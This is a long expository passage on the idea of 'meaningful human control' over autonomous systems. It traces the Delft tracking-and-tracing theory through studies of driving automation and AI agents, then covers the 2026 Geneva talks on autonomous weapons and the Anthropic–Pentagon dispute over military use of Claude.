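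The Delft theory has become the fullest attempt so far to build a research programme around the phrase "meaningful human control". Delft now has a Centre for Meaningful Human Control. Much of its work concerns cars, which Russell and colleagues had recommended as a test-bed in 2015.

### A theory borrowed from free will

The theory starts from the old free will question of when a person controls an action well enough to be responsible for it. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential answer in 1998. They argued that responsibility requires "guidance control", which has two conditions. First, the process that produces the action must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason against the action would usually have prevented it. A man with severe agoraphobia fails this condition if he sees someone in trouble in the street and knows he should help but can't make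 himself leave the house. Second, the process must be the person's own. Brainwashed people may respond to reasons very well, but they fail this condition because the reasons are somebody else's. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets it because they chose that method, so they are responsible for the result.

Fischer and Ravizza held that responsibility depends on how a process responds to reasons, and they didn't require human choices to escape cause and effect. This makes their theory usable for machines, because a machine can be part of such a process, along with the people who design and use it. If responsibility depended on a special power that only humans have, anyone who handed a decision to a machine would lose responsibility for it.

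The Delft theory's starting point also differs from the campaigners'. Article 36 based its case partly on people's ability to choose otherwise, whereas Fischer and Ravizza ask only how the process behind an action would respond to different reasons.

### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to turn the first condition into tracking. A thermometer tracks temperature because its mercury would stand higher if the room were warmer, and wouldn't move if only the humidity changed. By contrast, a tennis fan might see Roger Federer win match point and conclude that he is this year's Wimbledon champion, not knowing that rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing last year's final. If Federer does go on to win, the fan is right only by luck, because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

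An autonomous system has to track both the relevant facts and the relevant human reasons. If there are children near a target, the system must detect them, and if its users have a moral reason to spare children, it must act differently. One image classifier separated photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake but still failed to track the facts, because it relied on snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A classifier that gave the right label on both snow and grass would track the animal. The Patriot computer had a similar fault, since it tracked flight paths and not enemy missiles.

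Whether a system tracks a single reason is fairly easy to measure. Suppose a car brakes in 98 of 100 trials with a child in the road and in 3 of 100 trials without one. The difference is 95 percentage points, the same kind of calculation as *d* − *f* for human supervisors. But the result holds only for the conditions in the trials. A tester who showed the faulty classifier only wolves on snow and huskies on grass would have given it a perfect score. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the right response across a great variety of situations, and accept that somebody may have to set a threshold for how reliable the response must be.

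### Tracing

Tracing comes from the condition that the process be the person's own. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, how it might affect the world, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. This understanding can come before the action. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the driver's decision to drink before driving. If someone secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility traces to that person instead.

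A weapon can fail this condition without anyone intending harm. Suppose its programmers know its limits well but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use. The commanders accept it, but they have had little training and overestimate the weapon. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so a mistake can't be traced back to anyone.

A deliberate war crime, however, can satisfy both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. The weapon responds to her reasons and she is clearly culpable, so it is under meaningful human control. They accept this result because they consider such control necessary but not sufficient for acceptable conduct. Their account gives campaigners less than they wanted, though it would let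 a court identify whom to convict.

The words "at least one" also make the tracing condition easy to satisfy. If they are read literally, one well-informed engineer who accepted responsibility could satisfy it for every car a company sells, however little the drivers understood. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make such checks possible.

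### Control with nobody in the loop

Neither condition requires human involvement at the moment of action, so a system can be under meaningful human control with nobody in the loop. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists might qualify if road builders gave it a separate lane without cyclists, in which case much of the control would come from the design of the road.

M. Roorda argued in 2016 that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and that they are to blame if they use it elsewhere. Either way, on this argument, nobody has to take part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly agree. They doubt that current procedures are enough, because a commander would have to assess the weapon's software, its vulnerability to hacking and its ability to follow the law, as well as the usual military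 questions. But they reject the view that a person must decide shortly before each attack, as Article 36's position seems to require. On their theory, the radar-hunting drone confined to a small area for ten minutes could be under meaningful human control with nobody watching it.

The example of the operator with the lamp, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote from Horowitz and Scharre's primer, shows the opposite case. A person is in the loop, but the weapon doesn't track that person's reasons.

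In practice, their position in 2018 was close to the campaigners'. They thought the robots of the time would not be under meaningful human control if allowed to start attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment. Unlike many campaigners, they thought future weapons might be under such control.

### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing are still too abstract for an engineer to build from. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to make them more concrete with four properties. The team of 13 included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers. They worked through two cases: a car that can complete a whole trip but needs its driver's constant supervision, and an AI system that scores job applicants' video interviews.

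The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain" and stay within it. Car makers already specify an operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions in which the automation works. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add what the system ought to do in those conditions. An engineer would interview drivers, cyclists and other affected people, list values such as safety, travel time and independence for the elderly, and then restrict the car accordingly. Geofencing can keep it out of certain streets, and software can block dangerous commands, as flight protection systems do in aircraft. The moral part of the boundary will remain unclear because people disagree about it.

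Humans and machines should also have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. Engineers have to decide, for example, whether the car needs to represent only a pedestrian's position and path, or also the person's age and intentions. They should test the car's assumptions about people against real behaviour and design displays that let the driver anticipate what the car will do. If the representations are incompatible, the driver may leave the steering to the car when its software requires the driver to steer.

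The third property is a matching of ability, authority and responsibility:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Suppose a distracted driver needs eight seconds to take over safely, but the car gives only three seconds' warning (invented figures). The driver has the authority to steer but not the ability to do it well, and shouldn't bear the responsibility. An engineer could make the car warn the driver earlier, monitor the driver's attention or slow to a safe stop. An employer with final authority over hiring has a similar problem if they approve a hiring system's recommendations without really assessing the candidates.

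Finally, explicit links should connect the machine's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone who decides how the system is designed or used should know at the time that they are responsible for the effects, and an investigator should later be able to trace a given outcome to the decision that led to it. An engineer would log design choices and their reasons alongside the car's actions. If the car pulls over after detecting an accident, it might remind the driver of the duty to help.

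Some of these properties are easier to measure than others. Manufacturers can measure takeover time in seconds and could compete to reduce it. An auditor can check that a log exists, but can't tell from it whether the person who approved a design understood its consequences. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, and leave open how much of each is needed.

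### What Tesla drivers wanted from their cars

Research on actual users began with *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), which reanalysed existing interviews with 103 people who had tested Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta; 99 of the interviews were usable. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. A program searched the transcripts for words about driving tasks, such as "brake", within about 20 words of terms such as "safe" or "trust". The researchers then judged whether the car had tracked the driver's reasons, meaning it had done what the driver wanted in that situation, and whether the driver felt safe or trusted the car.

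Added up over accelerating, braking, lane changing and lane keeping, their counts are as follows:

| Driver's perception | Reasons tracked | Reasons not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Every time a driver felt unsafe, the car had failed to do what the driver wanted. But drivers also felt safe in 13 of the 50 cases where it had failed. Some were confident they could take over. One almost always kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. Others decided the car had made the better choice, like the driver whose car changed into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be.

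The 37 to 0 result is limited evidence, because the researchers inferred both tracking and whether drivers felt safe from the same remarks. A complaint that the car felt unsafe because it braked too hard largely determines both classifications. The 13 exceptions are more informative, since they show that drivers can feel safe when tracking fails. Suryana and colleagues considered only the driver's reasons, and they recommended that future studies include data from the car and the views of other road users.

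### Steering towards a motorcyclist

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) collected data on both drivers' behaviour and their opinions. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, used a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. The simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane rural road, and participants could steer it but not change its speed. They had to overtake nine slower vehicles while facing oncoming traffic.

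The researchers compared two ways of dividing the steering. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation apply force to the wheel at the same time. In traded control, the automation stops steering when the driver's force passes a low threshold, and starts to take over again after the driver has relaxed for more than a second. Each participant drove once manually and then four times in each mode, in random order.

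In every automated drive, the system failed without warning, steering towards a motorcyclist as if its sensors had missed the bike. It would hit the motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told participants that the system might fail and that they would need to step in. After each drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, for example that they had sufficient control, that the car understood their intentions and that they felt responsible. Five came from the last three of the four design properties, and the other two concerned safety and trust.

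Four of the eight predicted differences between the modes appeared. With shared control, drivers reacted to the failure 1.33 standard deviations faster, and their shortest time to collision was longer. They also used less peak force and intervened more often. Exploratory analyses suggested that they also felt more in control.

The links between behaviour and feelings were much weaker. George and colleagues predicted 15 links and confirmed one: drivers were less inclined to say that the car understood them when they and the automation had pushed the wheel in opposite directions (*p* = 0.001). A second link was significant but contradicted the prediction, because drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure felt more in control (*p* = 0.014). One possible explanation is that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which feels more like steering, but the result could also be due to chance.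 At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 15 tests would produce 0.75 false positives on average if no links existed. After a standard correction for the number of tests, the confirmed link would remain significant but the reversed one would not. With 24 participants, the experiment may also have missed weaker links.

Even the confirmed link is awkward for the theory, because the car's automation followed a pre-recorded path and never adapted to the driver. George and colleagues point out that careful tuning of the steering might be enough to make drivers feel understood. A manufacturer could therefore improve its questionnaire scores without making the car respond to any additional human reasons.

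A critic can fairly conclude that people may feel in control without being in control. George and colleagues say much the same, and describe their work as a first step towards relating perceptions to behaviour. Their approach is still partly defensible, because tracing requires somebody to understand that they are responsible, and asking people is a sensible way to find out whether they do. Participants gave fairly high ratings for responsibility in both modes. But the researchers had reminded them of their role beforehand, and an owner who has driven without incident for six months may feel differently.

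The behavioural half of the experiment comes close to meeting the four conditions for a technical problem. It specifies what is being controlled, the car's steering, and measures how quickly the driver responds and how near the car comes to a collision. George and colleagues have published their data and analysis scripts, other laboratories could build the same failure into a simulator, and the experiment compared two methods on the same measures. The questionnaire half doesn't yet have a measure that reliably correlates with any of the driver's behaviour.

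### A score for the policymaker

Both driving studies looked only at the driver's reasons. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) gives formulas for three people with an interest in how a car passes a cyclist: a policymaker, the driver and the cyclist. Each person's formula scores the car's path at every moment, and their overall score is the average over the whole path.

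The policymaker cares about lane markings. Let *d* be the car's distance from the centre line in metres, positive in its own lane and negative beyond the line. The policymaker's score at each moment is 1 in the car's own lane, and otherwise

*s* = e<sup>0.2*d*</sup>

Suppose an overtaking manoeuvre lasts ten seconds, and the car is 1.5 metres over the line for four of them. The score during those four seconds is e<sup>−0.3</sup>, or 0.74, and the average is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.74) / 10 = 0.90. If the car goes 3 metres over, the average falls to 0.82. The constant 0.2 sets how severe the penalty is. If it were 2, the averages would be 0.62 and 0.60, so a small incursion would count almost as heavily as a large one.

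Because the scores are averages, the policymaker's score rises from 0.82 to 0.97 if the car follows the cyclist for a minute before making the same 3-metre manoeuvre, even though the car spends just as long on the wrong side of the road. A safety engineer would probably want the worst moment to count separately.

The driver's formula takes account of time spent stuck behind the cyclist, and the cyclist's covers safe distance and comfort. To choose a path, somebody has to weigh the three scores against each other. Here is an example in which every figure except the policymaker's is invented:

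| | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Equal weights | Policymaker counts four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Overtake, 3 metres over | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The car overtakes with equal weights and stays behind with the heavier weight. The formulas make the disagreement precise but don't determine whose reasons should prevail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately left this open and allowed the relevant reasons to come from designers, legislators or others as well as users. For cars, they suggested that the system should always obey traffic law and sometimes follow unwritten conventions, but perhaps not an individual driver's peculiar reading of the rules.

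The scores at least include the cyclist, who is neither the car's user nor its designer. A similar formula for a weapon could include the patients in a clinic beside the target, but few people would accept that a good score for the commander makes up for a bad score for the patients.

Researchers can also ask people what they think a car is taking into account, instead of writing a formula. In the questionnaire from *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), respondents watch a video of a car overtaking a cyclist. At seven moments, they rate from 0 to 100 how far the car considers each person's intentions. For some ratings, they imagine being the cyclist or the policymaker. In at least one scenario, however, the introduction already states whose wishes the car considers and whose it ignores, which makes the ratings hard to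 interpret.

### Testing whether reasons make a difference

A more basic objection is that nobody can measure whether a machine responds to reasons. This is a particular worry with vision-language models, which take in images and text and can explain their driving decisions in words, because the explanation may be a rationalisation that had nothing to do with the decision.

In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) reply by ignoring a model's explanation of its decision and testing what changes that decision. Their case comes from a real drive in which a Tesla came up behind a cyclist on a narrow road where double yellow lines forbid overtaking. They ask the model whether to overtake or stay behind, once with only a description of its task and once with human reasons, such as safety and efficiency, added to the instructions and everything else unchanged. They then vary the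 time until an oncoming car arrives, whether anyone is waiting behind the car, and how long the car has been following the cyclist.

Adding the reasons significantly shifted the model's decisions towards what driving experts recommended. The effect varied with the circumstances, so the model responded to some considerations more than others. This answers the objection because the test measures a reason by how much it changes the model's decisions, much as Nozick's conditions do.

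The agreement with experts is weaker evidence than the shift. In a preliminary stage, Suryana and colleagues looked for the combination of model and prompting method that best matched the experts once the reasons were included, so this selection produced some of the agreement. The tests with varied circumstances are less open to this criticism, but they concern only tracking. A model could respond perfectly to every reason on the list even if nobody at the car company understood it or accepted responsibility for it.

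### From cars to AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply the theory to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a professor's correspondence. It deals with dozens of messages an hour, so checking each one would defeat the purpose of having the agent. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary, but students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week it turns away far too many of them. Suppose it declines 12 of 20 requests from students and 8 of 40 from everybody else. Those rates, 60 and 20 per cent, would alarm a professor who takes teaching seriously.

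Baum and colleagues explain the failure with a distinction that Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio drew for cars. Proximal reasons concern the next action, such as braking for a pedestrian. Distal reasons are broader plans and values, such as getting home safely rather than quickly. A car, like the agent, can respond well to every proximal reason and still fail to respond to the distal ones.

Their remedy is to have the professor write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. The agenda states the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back. Afterwards the professor looks for patterns in what the agent did and revises the agenda. The professor remains answerable for the result, even a refusal nobody could have foreseen.

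Baum and colleagues also use the agenda to answer an objection about whose reasons count. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) had found an ambiguity in the Delft theory. As Baum and colleagues describe his argument, the system should track what people have good reason to do, not merely what motivates them. But some good reasons apply to everyone. If a car avoids a child because anybody ought to, its behaviour doesn't identify a particular person as its controller, and the link to responsibility is lost. Baum and colleagues reply that the agenda's reasons belong to the professor's roles as a supervisor of these students and a member of this university. This works for the professor, but they concede that it limits the theory to cases where somebody occupies such a role. The reply may suit armies, which define roles in detail. It helps less with the cyclist, who has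 an interest in the car's behaviour but no role in directing it.

This work is philosophical, and so far no experiment has tested it. A tester could adapt the method used on driving models by changing one line of the agenda, for example to give students priority, and checking whether the agent's refusals change. Baum and colleagues expect current systems to have trouble meeting their requirements, and argue that nobody should deploy a high-risk agent until it can meet them.

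Tracing may be harder to achieve than tracking when an agent produces a lot of work. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) applies both conditions to research written with language models, and calls for records that let readers trace the text back to a person who understood and endorsed it. Keeping these records is so laborious that the models compiled them from the raw session logs, under the author's direction. The author acknowledges this dependence, but a person must still check the records used as evidence of human control.

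Other writers use the phrase "meaningful human control" more loosely. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, first credit the Delft philosophers with introducing it and a few pages later credit Article 36. They propose that in high-risk uses, including autonomous weapons, a human should make the final decision and AI should only support them. The Delft theory doesn't require that, so two people who both cite the theory could still disagree about whether a weapon needs a human in the loop.

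### Who cites whom

The Delft researchers have drawn on AI safety from the beginning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the 2015 research priorities. They also cite an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, for its story about a program that was meant to spot enemy tanks but learned to recognise the weather instead. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend methods from research on value alignment, which tries to give AI systems the right objectives. One method is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what a person wants from what the person does. This method comes from the same Berkeley group as the off-switch game.

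Clear examples of borrowing in the other direction are hard to find. By March 2026, Delft's research portal listed 208 Scopus citations for *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, enough to show that the paper is well known but not which fields use it. The main experiments on shutdown and scalable oversight measure success in other ways, such as compliance with a stop request or the accuracy of a judge. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) also takes a different approach, proposing to measure an AI system's "agency" from its internal activity so that regulators could set a hard limit on it. This would restrict how far a system can pursue its own goals, whereas tracking and tracing concern whose reasons the system responds to and who answers for the result.

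## The November 2026 treaty talks in Geneva

From 2024 to 2026, an expert group of CCW members worked on rules for autonomous weapons, described in the United Nations' *Provisional agenda* (2026) as "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". States would thus discuss the content of the rules before deciding whether to make them legally binding. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 and left that decision to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November.

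Most states at the conference wanted a binding treaty, but they didn't get a mandate to negotiate one. They agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, and left open whether it would be legally binding.

### Who wanted a treaty

In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, that were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, proposed a schedule. They wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign's count had reached 98 (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), while the Guardian put the number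 at more than 100.

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the August count covered states ready to negotiate on a particular text and the November count covered states that supported binding law. Some of the 98 may also be outside the CCW, as a few of the 70 were. Even if all 98 belonged to the convention, they would make up 77 per cent of its 128 members, well short of consensus.

Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules. The US government largely prefers that each state impose its own controls, in line with the law of war. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States wrote that it "robustly engages in discussions" about these weapons and encouraged other states to do the same. A government can take part in discussions indefinitely without entering negotiations. Britain, which had opposed a ban in 2013, did not back the Irish statement.

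### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Løvold (2026) followed the wording through the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. This is the most detailed account, although it comes from Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
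| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The majority dropped the word "protocol" and then the promise of binding rules, hoping to win the support of Russia and the United States. Russia still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The session ended just before five in the morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

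The new mandate is slightly stronger than the old one, since states now have to work on an instrument and not just on elements of one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, calling it a "significant achievement", though she conceded that others might view it less favorably. Max Tegmark, whose institute had called for a ban in 2015, described it as an "empty agreement". His description seems more accurate legally, because any member can still veto a binding text in 2028.

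### What became of "meaningful"

Under the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "meaningful" does not appear in the draft, and it is unclear which states pressed for the change. "Appropriate" and "judgement" recall the American directive, "control" was the campaigners' word, and British doctrine already used "context-appropriate".

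The new phrase also has a narrower purpose. In the December draft, human judgement and control are needed to ensure that the use and effects of a weapon comply with international law. This makes control a means of complying with existing law, whereas Article 36 had wanted it to be a separate legal requirement.

The draft also drops Article 36's call for human control over individual attacks. It refers instead to the use and effects of a weapon, and asks states to limit how many engagements a weapon may carry out on its own. One human decision could therefore cover several strikes.

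In September 2025, states were still arguing about what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The International Committee of the Red Cross kept the older phrase in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urging states on 18 November 2026, in the middle of the conference, to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force".

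### What an engineer could check

The December draft lists measures states should take to ensure human judgement and control, and others for testing, training and accountability. Many of these measures can be turned into tests, such as the illustrative ones below. The last column lists the draft's own qualifications or omissions.

| Measure in the draft | Possible test | What the draft leaves open |
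|---|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Fly missions with tempting targets just outside each limit and count violations | How wide the limits may be |
| No significant change to the mission without a person, including through machine learning | Compare the weapon's settings and software before and after a mission | "Significantly" |
| Deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Time the shutdown, with and without jamming | "Timely" |
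| Use only against military objects | Mix in civilian vehicles and count strikes on them | An acceptable rate |
| Users understand the weapon's capabilities and limits | Ask trained users to predict its behaviour, then run the trial | A passing score |
| Less automation bias | Plant wrong recommendations and count how many users stop | "As much as possible" |

The first of these tests is the simplest, but the number of missions it requires depends on the failure rate that testers must rule out. Suppose a weapon stays inside its area on all 300 test missions. If it strayed 1 per cent of the time, the chance of that result would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent, so testers could be fairly confident that the true rate was lower. To show a rate below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 missions without straying, which in practice means simulation. The draft asks for realistic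 simulations but doesn't give the rate they should establish.

Commanders can set the limits as wide as they like. The hypothetical drone that hit a radar beside a clinic would pass every test in the first row, and so would the same drone confined to a small area for ten minutes. An inspector could distinguish the two missions only by the draft's requirement that those responsible can "adequately" anticipate the effects, and the draft does not quantify "adequately".

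The deactivation measure is weaker than it sounds because the draft joins its two halves with "and/or". A manufacturer could leave out the abort command and comply by fitting only a timer that destroys the drone after two hours. Nobody could then stop the drone in the 80th minute, when the radar's crew has parked by the clinic.

Some of the most worrying weapons might comply with all the numerical limits. Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] "AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, about two years earlier. A Ukrainian drone maker said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Such a swarm operates in a bounded area and makes at most ten engagements, and its user can anticipate the effects. It would most clearly break the restriction to military objects, because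 it targets people.

The Red Cross wanted to turn that restriction into a firm rule. Its August working paper, ICRC (2026), proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and limiting targets to military objectives "by nature". A tank is military by nature, but a school becomes a military objective only through its use, for example if an army puts its headquarters there. The rule would help engineers as well as civilians, because a system can be trained to recognize a tank by its shape, but not to tell from a school's shape what the building is being used for. In a similar appeal that month, quoted in Kampmark (2026), *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General also asked for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

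The December draft lists testing and training as things states should do "in addition to their legal obligations", so a state could skip the tests without breaking any new rule. Stop Killer Robots objected to this in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, and asked the group to delete the quoted words so that the measures could become obligations themselves.

### The last fifteen hours in September

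By August the draft was stricter. ICRC (2026) refers to a paragraph that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, none of which the December version had explicitly required. The ICRC thought that this paragraph, together with a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practical form.

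American and Russian diplomats then had part of this removed. They rewrote the text in the final 15 hours of the September session and deleted the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026). IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which draws on the same investigation, reports that they also removed a requirement for people to review targets chosen by AI. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a third deletion, which concerned ethical considerations. It adds that the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and that smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes.

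For an engineer, the first deletion is probably the most serious, because testers can measure both predictability and reliability. Human review of targets is also easy to verify, but it may achieve little, as the example of the operator with the lamp shows. Ethical considerations are hard to test.

The American position is odd because the Pentagon already demands much of this from its own weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, they must "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" and be retested if machine learning changes how they operate. The United States probably objects because it can change its own directive alone but would need other countries' agreement to change a treaty, not because the requirements are impossible to meet. By late September, the Pentagon had not published the update to the directive ordered in June.

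### Is the draft precise enough to build to?

The provisional treaty text is arguably more specific than the early talks were. In 2014 UNIDIR could only list factors to consider, such as time and area. By 2025 diplomats had a provisional text under which states would limit those factors, prevent weapons from changing their own missions and counter automation bias. The ICRC described the measures on human judgement and control as practical operational guidance. A company that wanted to comply would know it needed a geofence, a clock, a counter, a shutdown mechanism and a training course, and companies could compete on how well each worked.

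The first objection concerns the final report's definition of the weapon. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compares it with the December draft, which described "a functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. The final version has "a combination" of them "operating together", which could include much looser arrangements. In a network, one drone may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a missile battery may fire, and the next strike may involve different machines. Sari concludes that it may not be possible to say in advance which combination counts as the weapon. The group's chair maintained that the new words mean the same as the old ones. If Sari is right, the change has made the definition less useful to testers, who can't be sure what they are supposed to test.

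The other half of the case against is that agreement kept depending on words that set no threshold. "Adequately", "timely" and "significantly" let a state accept a measure without knowing whether its own weapons would pass. When the text included a requirement that a tester could have measured, such as reliability, two governments had it removed. A consensus rule encourages this, since the state with the most to lose from a precise requirement can always hold out for a vaguer one.

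A text adopted by consensus can still be precise. The CCW's amended protocol on mines, adopted by consensus in 1996, sets numerical limits in its technical annex. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, no more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. A laboratory can check both figures. The December draft is about as precise as a mine protocol requiring self-destruction "in a timely manner" would be. It specifies what engineers should measure, which the phrase "meaningful human control" never did by itself, but not what result would count as failing.

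## The 2026 dispute over military use of Anthropic's models

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon under terms that ruled out using them for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, demanded that the company drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and the government responded by trying to cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors.

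### From a usage policy to two courts

Judge Lin set out the dates, most of them undisputed, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 with the two limits in place. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

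Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael called the limits "just not workable" (Dellinger, 2026, *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*). On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

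Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. But the next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, under separate laws, and got opposite results. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In Washington, the federal appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation. The judges wrote that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted it (order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two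 votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by that month. Both lawsuits concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier, so the judges didn't have to decide how much human control a weapon needs.

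### Three wordings and one officer

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown. According to Fortune (2026), it accepted the "any lawful use" language that Anthropic had rejected, but it added terms, which it published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Anthropic's definition of a fully autonomous weapon comes from *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

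The table compares two cases. In one, a model ranks possible targets and an officer must approve each one before a strike. In the other, the weapon attacks the top-ranked target without anyone's approval.

| | Wording | Officer approves each target | Nobody approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets" | Allowed | Prohibited |
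| Pentagon | "All lawful uses" | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful |
| OpenAI | Not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Allowed | Depends on law and policy; OpenAI says its technical set-up prevents it |

None of the three wordings includes the word "meaningful", and all of them would allow the officer's case. Amodei called partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". The wordings also don't require the officer to have enough time or information. The imaginary officer with 20 seconds for each strike and the operator with the lamp would therefore satisfy Anthropic as fully as the officer with three minutes.

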